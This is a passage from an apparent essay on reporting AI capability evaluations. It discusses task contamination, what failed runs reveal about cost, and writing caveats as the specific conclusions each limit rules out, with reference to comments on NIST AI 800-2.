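Now suppose the model succeeds in 75% of its runs. The small budget and the lack of internet access no longer matter, because the model succeeded despite them, but contamination does. If the model scored 85% on the public tasks and 65% on the unpublished ones, the gap would suggest that it had seen some solutions. The public tasks could also be easier, or the gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 26 points with only 20 tasks in each half. The laboratory could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to use the score on the unpublished tasks as its main result. That score, 65%, is also above 50%, so the conclusion would stay the same.

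The amount spent on an unsolved task is weak evidence of what an attacker would pay. If five runs all fail at $3 each, the laboratory can only rule out a cost per success below about $7, at 95% confidence.

### Whether anyone reads the caveats

One objection to such plans is that readers skip long lists of limitations, and many will see only the score or a headline. Engadget's headline on Zero Energy, for example, didn't mention the router error or the missing defenders. The problem gets worse when results reach people who don't know the field. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider non-technical readers. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights on NIST's second draft warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence.

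The other objection is that caveats can excuse a weak test. An evaluator who knows that 10 million tokens are too few can say so in the report instead of paying for longer runs. The report then looks careful, although the evaluator could have fixed the problem.

A plan can answer the second objection well by stating which conclusion each limit rules out. "The token budget was limited" is true of every evaluation and doesn't restrict how anyone uses the result. "A low score will not show that the model lacks the skill" means that the laboratory can't use this test to justify releasing the model without further checks. If the test was supposed to support that decision, the laboratory has to change the test. In the worked plan, running all 200 attempts with 50 million tokens would cost about $2,000 at AISI's average. An improvement that cheap is better than a caveat, but a caveat is reasonable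 when the alternative is a study with 160 people.

Writing limits this way also helps evaluators with little money decide which practices to put first, a question the Network leaves open. They should pay for the check that would remove the most damaging limit. A laboratory that wants to argue from a low score should spend on larger budgets, better elicitation and runs without safeguards, while one that wants to warn about a high score should spend on unpublished tasks, realistic starting access and defenders.

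It answers the first objection less well, because a list of 13 forbidden conclusions is still long. Evaluators can shorten it once they have the score, since most limits matter only after a low score or only after a high one. They can then warn against the two or three most tempting wrong conclusions in the same paragraph as the score and leave the rest in the plan. Some readers will still quote only the score, but they will have to leave out the limits stated beside it.
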